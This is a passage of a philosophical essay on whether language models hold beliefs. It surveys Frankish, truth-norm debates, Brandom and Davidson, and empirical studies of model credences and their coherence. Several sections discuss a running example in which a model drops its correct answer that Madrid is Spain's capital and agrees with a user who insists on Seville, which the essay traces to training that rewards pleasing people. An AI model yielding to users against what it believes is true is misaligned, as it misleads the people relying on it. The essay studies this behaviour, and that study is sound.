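Frankish accepts that language models can be assigned beliefs, but rejects most of the desires we would naturally assign with them. We inform people because we want them to know things, and warn them because we want them safe. These desires come from our needs as social creatures who have to stay alive. A language model has no needs, so on Dennett's own rules we shouldn't assign it those desires. Frankish assigns it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which means answering each text with another that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation, that is, informative, truthful, relevant and clear. In the Balzac exchange, the model believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv, believed that saying so was a good move, and wanted to make a good move. Frankish says that it wasn't telling him anything, because chatbots don't assert, advise, warn or apologise,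 although users may well feel that they do.

This fits the Madrid case rather well. The user's messages can change the rules of the game, as when he asks for a story or a poem. A user who keeps insisting on Seville may have changed what counts as a cooperative reply, so that the model's answer of "Seville" and its apology are both moves in the game, and its belief about Spain stays the same. But Frankish attributes more desires than this to people because what they say connects with so much else that they do. Some language models now search, buy things and write to people, and as they do more of this, a single desire to play a game of text explains less of their behavior. Frankish could reply that these systems still have no needs, but he would then be relying more on where desires come from than on what they predict, which is awkward for someone who has adopted Dennett's standard.

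Frankish also thinks that people have a second kind of belief beyond the basic kind. A person can commit to a sentence as a premise, reason from it and act on the result. He calls these commitments superbeliefs. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it concludes that she should avoid the crackers, and does so. A language model can produce all the sentences in that reasoning, but on his account it only makes conversational moves with them, and lacks the needs and the more basic abilities to use the conclusion.

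## The case that belief requires norms and commitment

A functional account of belief describes what a believer tends to do. Many philosophers think this leaves out the fact that a believer can get something wrong. They hold that a state is a belief only if some standard of correctness applies to it, and some add that a believer must answer to other people for what she believes. Interpretationists also assume that believers are rational, but only because the assumption yields good predictions. If belief involves real obligations, a language model could lack beliefs even if attributing beliefs to it always predicted its behavior correctly.

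### Why a false belief is a mistake

Bernard Williams expressed this idea as the slogan that beliefs aim at truth in his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973). He wanted to explain why nobody can believe something at will. Suppose someone offers Ana, the travel agent, €1,000 to believe that Seville is the capital of Spain. She can say it is and book trains as if it were, but she can't believe it just for the money. If she could, she would know she had acquired the belief regardless of whether it was true, and Williams thought she could then hardly regard it as a belief about how things are.

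Ana can suppose that Seville is the capital whenever she likes, for example to help a novelist plan a story, and her supposition isn't defective just because it is false. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. Nothing is wrong if this person only imagines it, but if they falsely believe it, their belief is defective even if the extra confidence helps them in the kitchen.

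Later philosophers disagreed about what it means for belief to "aim" at something. David Velleman thought that imagining and believing both involve treating a proposition as true, but that belief differs because we form, revise and drop it in response to signs of whether it is true, often without conscious effort. Nishi Shah started from deliberation. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it will rain tomorrow, you end up asking whether it will rain. Shah thought this happens because you are already using the concept of belief when you ask, and that concept includes the rule that a belief is correct only if it is true. Ralph Wedgwood made the rule part of the nature of belief, so that a state it didn't apply to wouldn't be a belief. A machine could perhaps meet Velleman's condition without deliberating, but Shah's argument is about thinkers who apply the concept of belief to themselves.

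The rule is harder to state than it looks. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, reviews several attempts, starting with this one:

$$\text{You ought to believe } p \text{ if and only if } p$$

If p is true, the rule tells you to believe it, so you ought to believe every truth there is. If p is false, the rule only tells you that you have no duty to believe it, which is no advice at all. Daniel Whiting therefore replaced "ought to" with "may":

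$$\text{You may believe } p \text{ if and only if } p$$

The rule now forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to be omniscient. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss objected that nobody could use such a rule. To apply it to the capital of Spain, Ana must first decide whether Madrid is the capital, and by then she already has a belief. Papineau replies that the rule can still guide her indirectly, by giving her a reason to follow other rules she can apply, such as consulting experts before making up her mind. He accepts that the truth norm makes sense, but doesn't think we have any reason to believe in it.

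### Hernandez Flowerman's argument

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that several common views about this norm imply that language models cannot have beliefs. She sorts the views into three groups.

- **No norms.** Belief has no norm in any sense. If Ana has a false belief about an ancient Assyrian king and it never affects anything, nothing has gone wrong.
- **Mere constitutivism.** There is a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Ana's belief is "incorrect" by definition, much as moving a bishop straight forward instead of diagonally is illegal by definition. Nothing follows about what she has reason to do.
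- **Normativism.** The norm has real force. Ana has done something that she ought not to have done, even though nobody will ever suffer for it.

Hernandez Flowerman concludes that language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs or intentions if either mere constitutivism or normativism is right. Here is one way to reconstruct her argument about belief. The premises aren't in her words, and the middle ones draw on an argument that Hofweber and colleagues present and then answer.

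1. A state is a belief only if a norm of truth applies to it, so that it is incorrect when its content is false.
2. The standards that apply to a language model's internal states depend on what those states are supposed to do.
3. Because of how developers build and train the model, its internal states are supposed to do only one thing, which is to help predict the next token.
4. A state can do this perfectly well even though its content is false.
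5. So no norm of truth applies to the model's internal states.
6. So the model has no beliefs.

Mere constitutivists, like normativists, accept premise 1. A chess piece that may move in any direction isn't a bishop, even though nobody has a duty to play chess. Likewise, a norm can be trivial and still determine which states are beliefs.

The argument is compatible with a model containing an accurate picture of the world. Suppose the training text includes so many novels with Seville as the capital of Spain that a false picture of Spain predicts the text better than a true one. A model with the false picture would be doing what its developers trained it to do. In a more realistic case, the true picture predicts the text better, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that its truth is then only a means to predicting text.

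Hernandez Flowerman's argument is better than the usual remark that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) complain that people who make such remarks rarely say which critical capacity the models lack. Hernandez Flowerman specifically claims that they lack a standard that makes a false state incorrect. Whether they do lack it depends on premise 3.

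### Models trained to be truthful

Premise 3 is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained, but the models people normally talk to have also been post-trained. If raters at that stage reward truthful replies, the weights have their values partly because those values led to truthful replies. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that truth can in this way become part of what the internal states are for, which can make those states beliefs.

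They describe two other ways for a model to acquire this standard. Developers could connect it to a camera, so that what is in front of the camera affects the model's internal states, as perception affects ours. They could also pretrain it on text selected for being true. Text that happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do, and a lucky choice of text doesn't give them a purpose.

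One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", and a state that leads the model to say so will produce the answer the raters wanted. Hofweber and colleagues reply that philosophers have long raised a similar worry about people, since we arguably see only how things appear. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where software checks the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on what a rater thinks. It is less clear that this training makes truth the standard for what the model says about other subjects, such as geography.

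Raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness and concision, which can conflict with truthfulness. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with them, training gives the model a standard of pleasing people alongside the standard of truthfulness. When the model gives in to the user who insists on Seville, its reply meets the first standard but fails the second. So it would be too strong to say that these models' states simply aim at truth. Still, premise 3, that their only job is to predict text, is probably false for models like this.

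This could satisfy mere constitutivists, who require only a standard of correctness. Normativists could reply that having a function is different from having an obligation. Papineau, who isn't a normativist, notes that evolution selected certain hormones because they make us aggressive in competition, but it doesn't follow that we ought to be aggressive. By the same reasoning, it doesn't follow that a model ought to have only true beliefs just because training selected a state for truthfulness. Hernandez Flowerman's conclusion is therefore easier for mere constitutivists to resist than for normativists.

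### Coherence and credence

If a system's beliefs are supposed to be true, they also shouldn't contradict one another, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues use this to work out when norms of coherence apply to a language model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. A pretrained model is also arational. People learn from a world without contradictions, but the model learned from internet text, which is full of them, and a good model of that text should reflect them. Once developers have trained the model to be truthful, contradictory beliefs count as a fault.

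There are also norms for credences. For example, your credence that it will rain and your credence that it won't should add up to 1. It isn't obvious what a language model's credences are, because the probabilities it computes are for tokens, not propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare how likely it is to agree with how likely it is to disagree:

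$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that disagree. Dividing by their sum leaves out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. In practice, counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough.

Suppose we ask a model whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, with the other 0.20 going to evasive replies. Its credence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. We then ask whether Madrid is *not* the capital of Spain, and it gives "yes" 0.15 and "no" 0.60, so its credence in the negation is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. The two credences add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the model is incoherent. The definition of credence is meant to allow this result, because a believer should be able to break a coherence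 norm.

Why is it a fault for credences to add up to 1.1? A standard answer uses the Brier score, which measures how far credences are from the truth. For each proposition, you take the difference between the credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false, and square it. Then you add up the squares, and a lower total is better. If Madrid is the capital, the model's score is

$$(1-0.9)^2 + (0-0.2)^2 = 0.05$$

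and if it isn't, the score is 1.45. A model with credences of 0.85 and 0.15, which add up to 1, would score 0.045 in the first case and 1.445 in the second. It would be closer to the truth whatever the capital of Spain is. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that do better in every possible case. That gives a believer who cares about truth a reason to be coherent, but it gives no such reason to a system that only has to predict incoherent text.

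The formula measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they accept that it won't work for a model that can lie. It also doesn't settle whether the model in the Madrid conversation changed its mind or was only placating the user. If we add the question about Seville to the end of that conversation, the model will probably say "yes", and the formula will give the model a high credence in either case.

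Incoherent answers are also ambiguous, because a model may contradict itself either by failing to meet a norm or by accurately learning contradictory text. One way to tell the difference is to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control. In related work with partly synthetic text, Hase and colleagues found that a model's probabilities largely tracked how incoherent the text was. But when they tried to update a model's beliefs, the results fell far short of those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who adjusts each credence by exactly as much as the new evidence supports.

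Other researchers have found similar departures. An ideal Bayesian's credences don't change in response to irrelevant information, but in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) irrelevant information made language models less confident and less accurate. The models did well when given true, relevant evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that some ways of updating with a language model come close to Bayesian updating, but that less principled shortcuts often perform better on tasks. This suggests that the models' probabilities are inaccurate to begin with, so that processing evidence perfectly can make performance worse.

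These results don't show whether the norms apply, since both an arational system and an irrational one can produce incoherent answers. Hofweber and colleagues think norms for updating don't yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. That conclusion seems premature for a model that can open the Spanish government's website. People also learn which city is a country's capital mostly by reading or hearing about it.

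### What a speaker owes after saying "Madrid"

Robert Brandom thinks the norms that matter most are social. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. The players keep score of each other's commitments (the claims each player has bound herself to) and entitlements (the claims she is in good standing to make). He prefers the term "doxastic commitment" to "belief", because "belief" can mean either what someone is prepared to avow or everything that follows from it.

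Suppose Ana tells a client that Madrid is the capital of Spain. This commits her to whatever follows from it, for example that a country with an embassy in the Spanish capital has one in Madrid. She is no longer entitled to say that the capital is Seville, unless she takes back her claim. The client may repeat her claim to other people, and if they question it, he can refer them to her. If someone gives her a serious reason to doubt it, she has to defend or withdraw it. The challenger may have to justify the challenge too. A client who says "No, it's Seville" five times has still given her only one unsupported claim.

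The model from the Madrid case plays this game competently for a while. It draws the right consequences, books the right train, and rejects a claim that conflicts with its own. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat the fact that something is red as a reason to think that it is coloured or that it isn't green. A language model does much better than the parrot here, at least in what it says.

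When the model gives in, it withdraws a claim that nobody has given it a reason to withdraw. People do this too, under enough pressure, so it doesn't show that the model was never playing. A bigger problem is that it isn't clear who could hold the model to its word. Within the conversation, the user can ask why it changed its answer. If he complains in a new conversation the next day, the new instance may have no record of what the old one said. He could complain to the travel company that runs the chatbot, and it might refund him. But a refund wouldn't show that the model had made a commitment, just as a bus company's paying for a brake failure doesn't show that the brakes had made one.

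A person who disowns a commitment loses something. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* gives the example of a driver who pleads incompetence to get out of a speeding ticket. She may avoid the fine but lose her licence. Similarly, others stop trusting someone to reason if she won't take responsibility for her mistakes in reasoning. The paper distinguishes adhering to norms in this way from merely behaving as they require, which is what engineers currently aim for in AI systems. If users stop trusting a travel chatbot, its developer loses customers, but it is hard to say what the chatbot loses.

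More training might not change this. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models fail to be language users because they lack normative status, and not simply because of their architecture or insufficient training. It calls what they produce "degenerate speech acts". On Brandom's account, normative status depends on how participants in a practice treat each other. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that the members of a community follow norms from their own point of view, while an outsider can describe the same practice in terms of dispositions. If this is right, people could in principle start to treat models as participants, and the models' lack of status would depend partly on how people treat them.

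Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that models already take part in the practice. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, users rely on that answer to plan trips. The answer licenses the inference that Paris is in France and rules out the inference that Lyon is the capital, and the model changes its answer when someone corrects it. Leighton therefore calls language models norm-sensitive participants. But in Leighton's view they aren't norm-responsible agents, because they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others could hold them accountable.

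This is only a partial reply to the case against belief, since Leighton says that the models form no beliefs, but it helps explain why people disagree. Leighton recommends asking whether we need each further requirement for the purpose at hand. A traveller can decide whether to rely on the chatbot's answer without settling whether the chatbot owns its claims, though she would need to know who owns them if she ended up in Seville and wanted a refund.

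### Davidson on the concept of belief

Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Suppose you believe that there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and are surprised to find no coin. Davidson thought that to be surprised, you have to realise that what you believed was false, not just move from one state to another. You therefore need the idea that a belief can differ from how things are. He also thought that creatures get this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share. He accepted that a dog barking up the wrong tree doesn't, strictly speaking, believe that the cat is up there.

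Researchers have tested whether language models can distinguish what is true from what someone believes. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a set of questions called KaBLE for this purpose, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in November 2025. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that they hold it, as in "I believe that Seville is the capital of Spain. Do I believe that Seville is the capital of Spain?" The right answer is yes, even though Seville isn't the capital.

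The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. All the models had trouble with false beliefs stated in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, explains that the models failed because they corrected the fact when the task was to recognise what the speaker believed. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* gets this nearly backwards, describing it as a failure to correct the user's false beliefs.

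The models may have lacked the concept of belief, and so failed to distinguish "you believe it" from "it is true". Or they may have made the distinction, but been so strongly disposed to correct errors that they addressed whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. The models did considerably better with a third person's false beliefs, which favours the second explanation, because a system without the concept should have failed in both cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

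Psychologists usually test for the concept of belief with the false belief task. In one version, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave a version of this task to 41 open-weight language models, partly to examine the theory that people acquire such reasoning in part from exposure to language. If the theory is true, it wouldn't be surprising if a system trained on enormous amounts of language acquired some of this reasoning too.

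*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that no amount of text would enable a language model to perform speech acts such as asserting. According to the paper, speech acts require an understanding of minds, which means understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the paper claims that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. The argument depends mostly on this claim, which is most plausible for a model that has only ever observed text, because correlations alone often don't show what causes what. It is less plausible for a model that runs programs, sees what happens and tries something else.

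Even a perfect score on the false belief task wouldn't satisfy Davidson, because he thinks that having the concept of belief involves having beliefs about beliefs. Someone who doubts that the model has any beliefs will also doubt that it has beliefs about beliefs, so the test gives only indirect support. Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief may also be too strong. Most three-year-olds fail the standard false belief task, but few people would conclude that they have no beliefs.

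### Doing without a norm of belief

Papineau rejects the assumption behind Hernandez Flowerman's argument. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs, but thinks the reasons are always ordinary ones. A doctor has a moral duty to find out which treatments work, but this doesn't show that there is a special norm of belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't show that there is a special norm of cars. A football fan should get his team's fixtures right because otherwise he will miss the match. Papineau thinks you do nothing wrong by having a false belief about the number of blades of grass on a lawn if nobody will ever be worse off for it.

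Papineau's hardest example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels great and is confident that he doesn't have it, so he never takes the simple test for it. We would call his belief unjustified, but Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong, since the truth would only make him miserable. Papineau compares this with chess. Moving your queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do it if you don't care about winning and winning would badly upset your opponent. When we call a move "best" or a belief "unjustified", we assess it by the standards of a practice, and we can still ask whether those standards matter in a given case.

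A constitutivist will reply that without the norm there would be no beliefs for us to value. Papineau answers with a thought experiment about a community of "schmelievers" (unrelated to Jordan in Schwitzgebel's example). Perception produces states in them that track the truth and guide their actions, as our beliefs do, but they have no general rule that such states should be true. Our word "belief" may not apply to these states, though Papineau doubts that it is so restrictive. Even if it is, that is a fact about how we classify people and doesn't show that the schmelievers are doing anything wrong.

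Someone who accepts this could grant Hernandez Flowerman's argument and say that language models are schmelievers. Their states wouldn't be called beliefs, but could still play the same role as beliefs. Whether they do is a separate question, and Papineau's positive account suggests how to approach it. He thinks each desire has the function of bringing about a particular result, such as getting food, while beliefs have no results of their own. Their function is to carry information that helps in selecting actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active. This function comes from a history of selection, which needn't be genetic and can take place within one lifetime.

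Papineau doesn't discuss machines. His account seems to allow training to count as the right kind of history, but it also requires desires that the beliefs help satisfy. On Frankish's view, a chatbot's only desire is to play the chat game, so its beliefs could help satisfy only that desire. A model that books trains and hotels for different users is a better candidate for having beliefs, if we can describe the goals it works towards as desires.

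Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, also argues against building norms into belief, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks that norms of belief exist and impose real obligations that nobody can opt out of, and that a norm couldn't do this if it were part of the nature of belief. Normativists treat a belief like a tennis serve, which is what it is because of the rules of tennis. Schnurr finds it more natural to compare a belief with a physical state such as boiling, which a liquid can be in whether or not any rule applies to it.

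One of her objections concerns what she calls lawless deviance. If a state counts as a belief only when the truth norm guides it to some extent, the normativist has to say how much guidance is enough, because people vary in how careful they are about evidence. Someone might be convinced that his neighbours are spying on him and ignore every sign that they aren't. If the norm no longer guides his conviction, the conviction isn't a belief and so doesn't violate the norm of belief. He would then escape criticism under that norm because he disregards evidence so thoroughly.

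Schnurr thinks the trouble comes from making any normative property necessary for belief, and she extends her criticism to views that define belief by its function. If she is right, Hernandez Flowerman's argument fails at its first premise. But Hofweber and colleagues' reply relies on the same premise, since they defend belief in some models by arguing that training gives the models' states the function of being true. Her criticism would also apply to Papineau's appeal to biological function. We would then need a purely descriptive account of belief, and Schnurr proposes one that starts from knowledge. On such an account, a model could have beliefs without being under any obligation, and even the most thorough training for truthfulness would not guarantee that it had them.

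## Whether a single inferred belief predicts what a model does

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Applying this view to a model requires checking such predictions on more than a handful of conversations. In September 2026 Smolin and Wilder did so with roughly 200,000 answers from nine language models. They tested whether an observer could use some of a model's answers to infer a single number for how strongly it believes something, and then use that number to predict its other answers.

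Accurate prediction alone wouldn't show that a model has beliefs, since you can predict a clock perfectly without supposing that it believes anything. Wilder adds that any behaviour looks rational if you attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent, so we need some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, statements and choices fit together. Decision theory provides one. For example, the more likely you think another player is the villain, the more willing you should be to vote against her.

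### Sixteen questions about one patient

One of the cases is a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. Smolin and Wilder took profiles like his from a US health survey and asked each model sixteen separate questions about whether the patient has chronic kidney disease:

- Three questions ask how likely the disease is: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges.
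- One asks whether to screen the patient.
- Four tell the model to screen him if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offer a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Four state that missing the disease is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

The last twelve questions pose four decisions in three different wordings. A bet that gains $r$ points and risks one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above

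$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

So a bet that gains 4 points is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%. By the same calculation, if missing the disease is four times as bad as a needless test, screening is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that follows its instructions should therefore give the same answer in all three wordings.

The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles argue about which of them are werewolves. The model reads everything one player could know at some point in the game, estimates how likely another player is to be a werewolf, and decides whether to vote that player out. In the third domain, the model reads about two conditions of a social-science survey experiment and predicts which one produced the higher average response. Each domain has 500 cases.

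For each case, Smolin and Wilder assume a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They also assume that $z$ accounts for everything the sixteen answers have in common, and that a higher $z$ always makes the model more likely to screen, bet or vote. Without the last assumption, $z$ could simply encode any sixteen answers in its decimal places, and we wouldn't call such a number a belief.

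### Predicting the remaining answers

Smolin and Wilder used about 64% of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on $z$, another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and the rest for testing. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions. They then estimated $z$ from the decisions and predicted the probability answers.

The predictions were scored on concordance and $R^2$. Concordance is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model gave different answers, so guessing would score 0.5. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ between 60% and 90%. Scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general capability.

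Smolin and Wilder found that the predictions did not noticeably improve when they used two hidden numbers instead of one, or when they used more flexible curves to relate $z$ to the answers. A second number could have captured, say, a general tendency to recommend tests, separate from the model's belief about the patient.

A harder test is to predict kinds of answers the observer has never seen. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and used it to predict decisions in the third, for example bets when the observer had seen no bets. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third, and then changed the domain and the wording at once. For the most capable models the rankings stayed almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The weaker models' scores were much lower than when the observer had examples of the same kind. So an observer who has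 seen a strong model judge patients and experiments can predict much of how it will bet on werewolves. This is good evidence for thin belief, because we use people's beliefs in the same way to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much worse summary.

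If $z$ is the belief behind the decisions, it should also include all the information about the patient that the model uses. Khurram Yamin and colleagues derived this condition in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Suppose two groups of patients have the same $z$ but the model screens only one of them. If the disease is more common in the screened group, the model must have used some information that $z$ leaves out. Smolin and Wilder found little such information for the highly capable models, on average below 5% on a relative scale.

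### From a belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder used this formula for decisions with a stated threshold:

$$\text{logit} \Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Here $\tau$ is the threshold that the instructions imply, $\alpha$ measures the model's general tendency to act or not act, and $\beta$ measures how sharply its decisions respond to the difference between its belief and the threshold.

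Suppose $\alpha$ is 0, the model's degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease is 0.6, and the instructions set the threshold for screening at one third. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and a probability of one third means odds of 0.5 to 1. The first odds are three times the second, so the formula gives odds of $3^\beta$ to 1 that the model will screen the patient. If $\beta$ is 4, the odds are 81 to 1, which is a probability of 0.99. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.63.

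If a patient's $z$ is 0.2, below the threshold, the model screens him with a probability of 0.06 when $\beta$ is 4 and 0.41 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The model with a $\beta$ of 4 nearly always does what its belief and its instructions require, unless the belief is close to the threshold. The model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 fails to screen more than a third of the patients it should screen on its own estimate, and screens two in five of those it shouldn't. Over thousands of patients we could still detect that $z$ makes a difference, but $z$ is little help in predicting what this model will do with any one patient.

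This makes it natural to say that $z$ guides the first model's decisions and only slightly influences the second's. But no value of $\beta$ marks where a slight influence becomes a belief, and even a very high $\beta$ describes a pattern in the model's answers. Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ from those answers, so the formula can't show whether a state inside the model causes both what it says about the patient and its decision to screen him.

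Smolin and Wilder also estimated, for each wording, how high $z$ had to be before the model was more likely than not to act. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they illustrate, this threshold was close to the instructed one whatever the wording. Weaker models had framing effects, meaning that equivalent wordings produced different thresholds. They often needed a higher $z$ to take a bet than to make the same decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake.

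They conclude that the weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. A thermometer with the wrong numbers printed on it still reads higher in warmer rooms. Similarly, a weak model may bet at the wrong odds but still be more willing to bet that a patient has the disease the more strongly it believes he has it.

### What a risk calculator would also pass

A hospital program might calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age, weight and medical history, and recommend screening if the risk is above a threshold that a doctor sets. The calculated risk predicts every recommendation, yet few people would say that the program believes the patient is ill. Predicting a system's decisions well in a single domain is therefore weak evidence that it has beliefs. Transfer between domains and wordings is stronger evidence, since the program couldn't play Werewolf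 or recognise its threshold in a description of a bet.

The test also makes the interpreter's job easy. Normally an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, as with the animal at the stream. Here the instructions usually tell the model what to want by stating a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The model then makes a single choice between two options, with one true-or-false fact unknown. A travel assistant has to combine beliefs about trains, hotels, opening hours and the client's taste, often without being told which decision to make next. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks for future work, so we don't yet know whether their method would predict behaviour as well there.

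They say explicitly that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results concern prediction and so support thin belief. A hidden number can predict what a model will do even if the model is not answerable for being wrong.

### Beliefs that change while the model reasons

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is partly random, so the same model can reason differently about the same patient. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to ask whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one instance of it.

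The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain. For each case, a model wrote five independent pieces of reasoning about a question such as how likely a player was to be a werewolf. The researchers then continued each piece in five separate instances and asked each instance for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. The first prompt didn't ask for a number, so the later answers weren't just copies of one already in the reasoning.

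Which branch an answer came from explained about half of the variation in the answers to a typical case. If the reasoning made no difference, answers from the same branch would be no more alike than answers from different branches. The models had seen the same evidence but reached different estimates depending on how they happened to reason about it.

In a second experiment, the models wrote twenty pieces of reasoning per case and answered all sixteen questions after each one. Smolin and Wilder then predicted an instance's decisions from its own probability answers or from those of an instance that had reasoned differently. Its own answers generally predicted its decisions better, sometimes by a lot. The other instance's answers usually still helped, which suggests that training gives instances similar beliefs that their reasoning then changes.

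People also change their minds by thinking. But if Ana the travel agent concluded on Monday that a hotel was probably full, and on Tuesday concluded from the same information that it probably wasn't, we would doubt that she had a settled opinion. This suggests that each instance can have a belief after reasoning, while the trained model has something more like a tendency to form certain beliefs. Both models are much weaker than the strongest ones that Smolin and Wilder tested, so the strongest may vary less.

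### Probabilities that don't fit together

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, however, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgements often violate identities from probability theory, such as the rule that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The judgements departed from these rules in much the same systematic ways as people's do. When models were asked repeatedly about the same event, their answers also varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement, which holds that people estimate a probability from a small sample of possibilities that come to mind.

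Those models are now old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent ones on the law of total probability, which is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model reads the track record of a news source and gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. It also says that a certain report is 0.9 likely to be true if the source is careful and 0.4 likely if it isn't. Then the probability that the report is true should be

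$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

If the model answers 0.6 when asked directly about the report, its judgements are inconsistent. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and other models did worse. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds. The gap in the example above is 0.69 on this scale. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. All the models came close to perfect coherence on plain calculations with every probability stated. The gaps grew when the evidence was in words such as "usually", and were largest when the model had to judge a claim made up of several linked parts. Even when every probability was stated, Haiku's direct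 answers about such claims were higher than the calculated ones by 0.22 on average.

Some incoherence arises because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to see whether the gap between direct and stepwise answers changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's was often on the same side of zero in every wording. This is worse for an interpreter, because even if she repeated the questions many times, asking directly would give her one estimate of Gemini's belief and asking in steps would give her another. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, but within every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth.

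*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often broke simple rules, for example by changing when the researchers described the same event differently. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. This fits the idea that each instance has its own beliefs, although Potash's two best models were nearly coherent across separate conversations. The paper also reports that, without reasoning, models updated their probabilities poorly even in a simple setting where a formula gives the right answer. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* measures such failures with the "information processing gap", the distance between a model's update and the one Bayes' theorem requires. It also found that departing from the theorem sometimes improved results, so a large gap doesn't always mean the model handled the problem badly.

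*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* separates whether an agent's probabilities obey the axioms from whether they match its decisions. Someone may think that rain is 70% likely and a dry day 40% likely, and still take an umbrella whenever her estimate of rain is high. Her estimates are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%, but she still acts on them. A mismatch between what a model says and what it does is therefore a more serious problem for attributing thin beliefs to it than incoherent probabilities are.

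### Betting against their own forecasts

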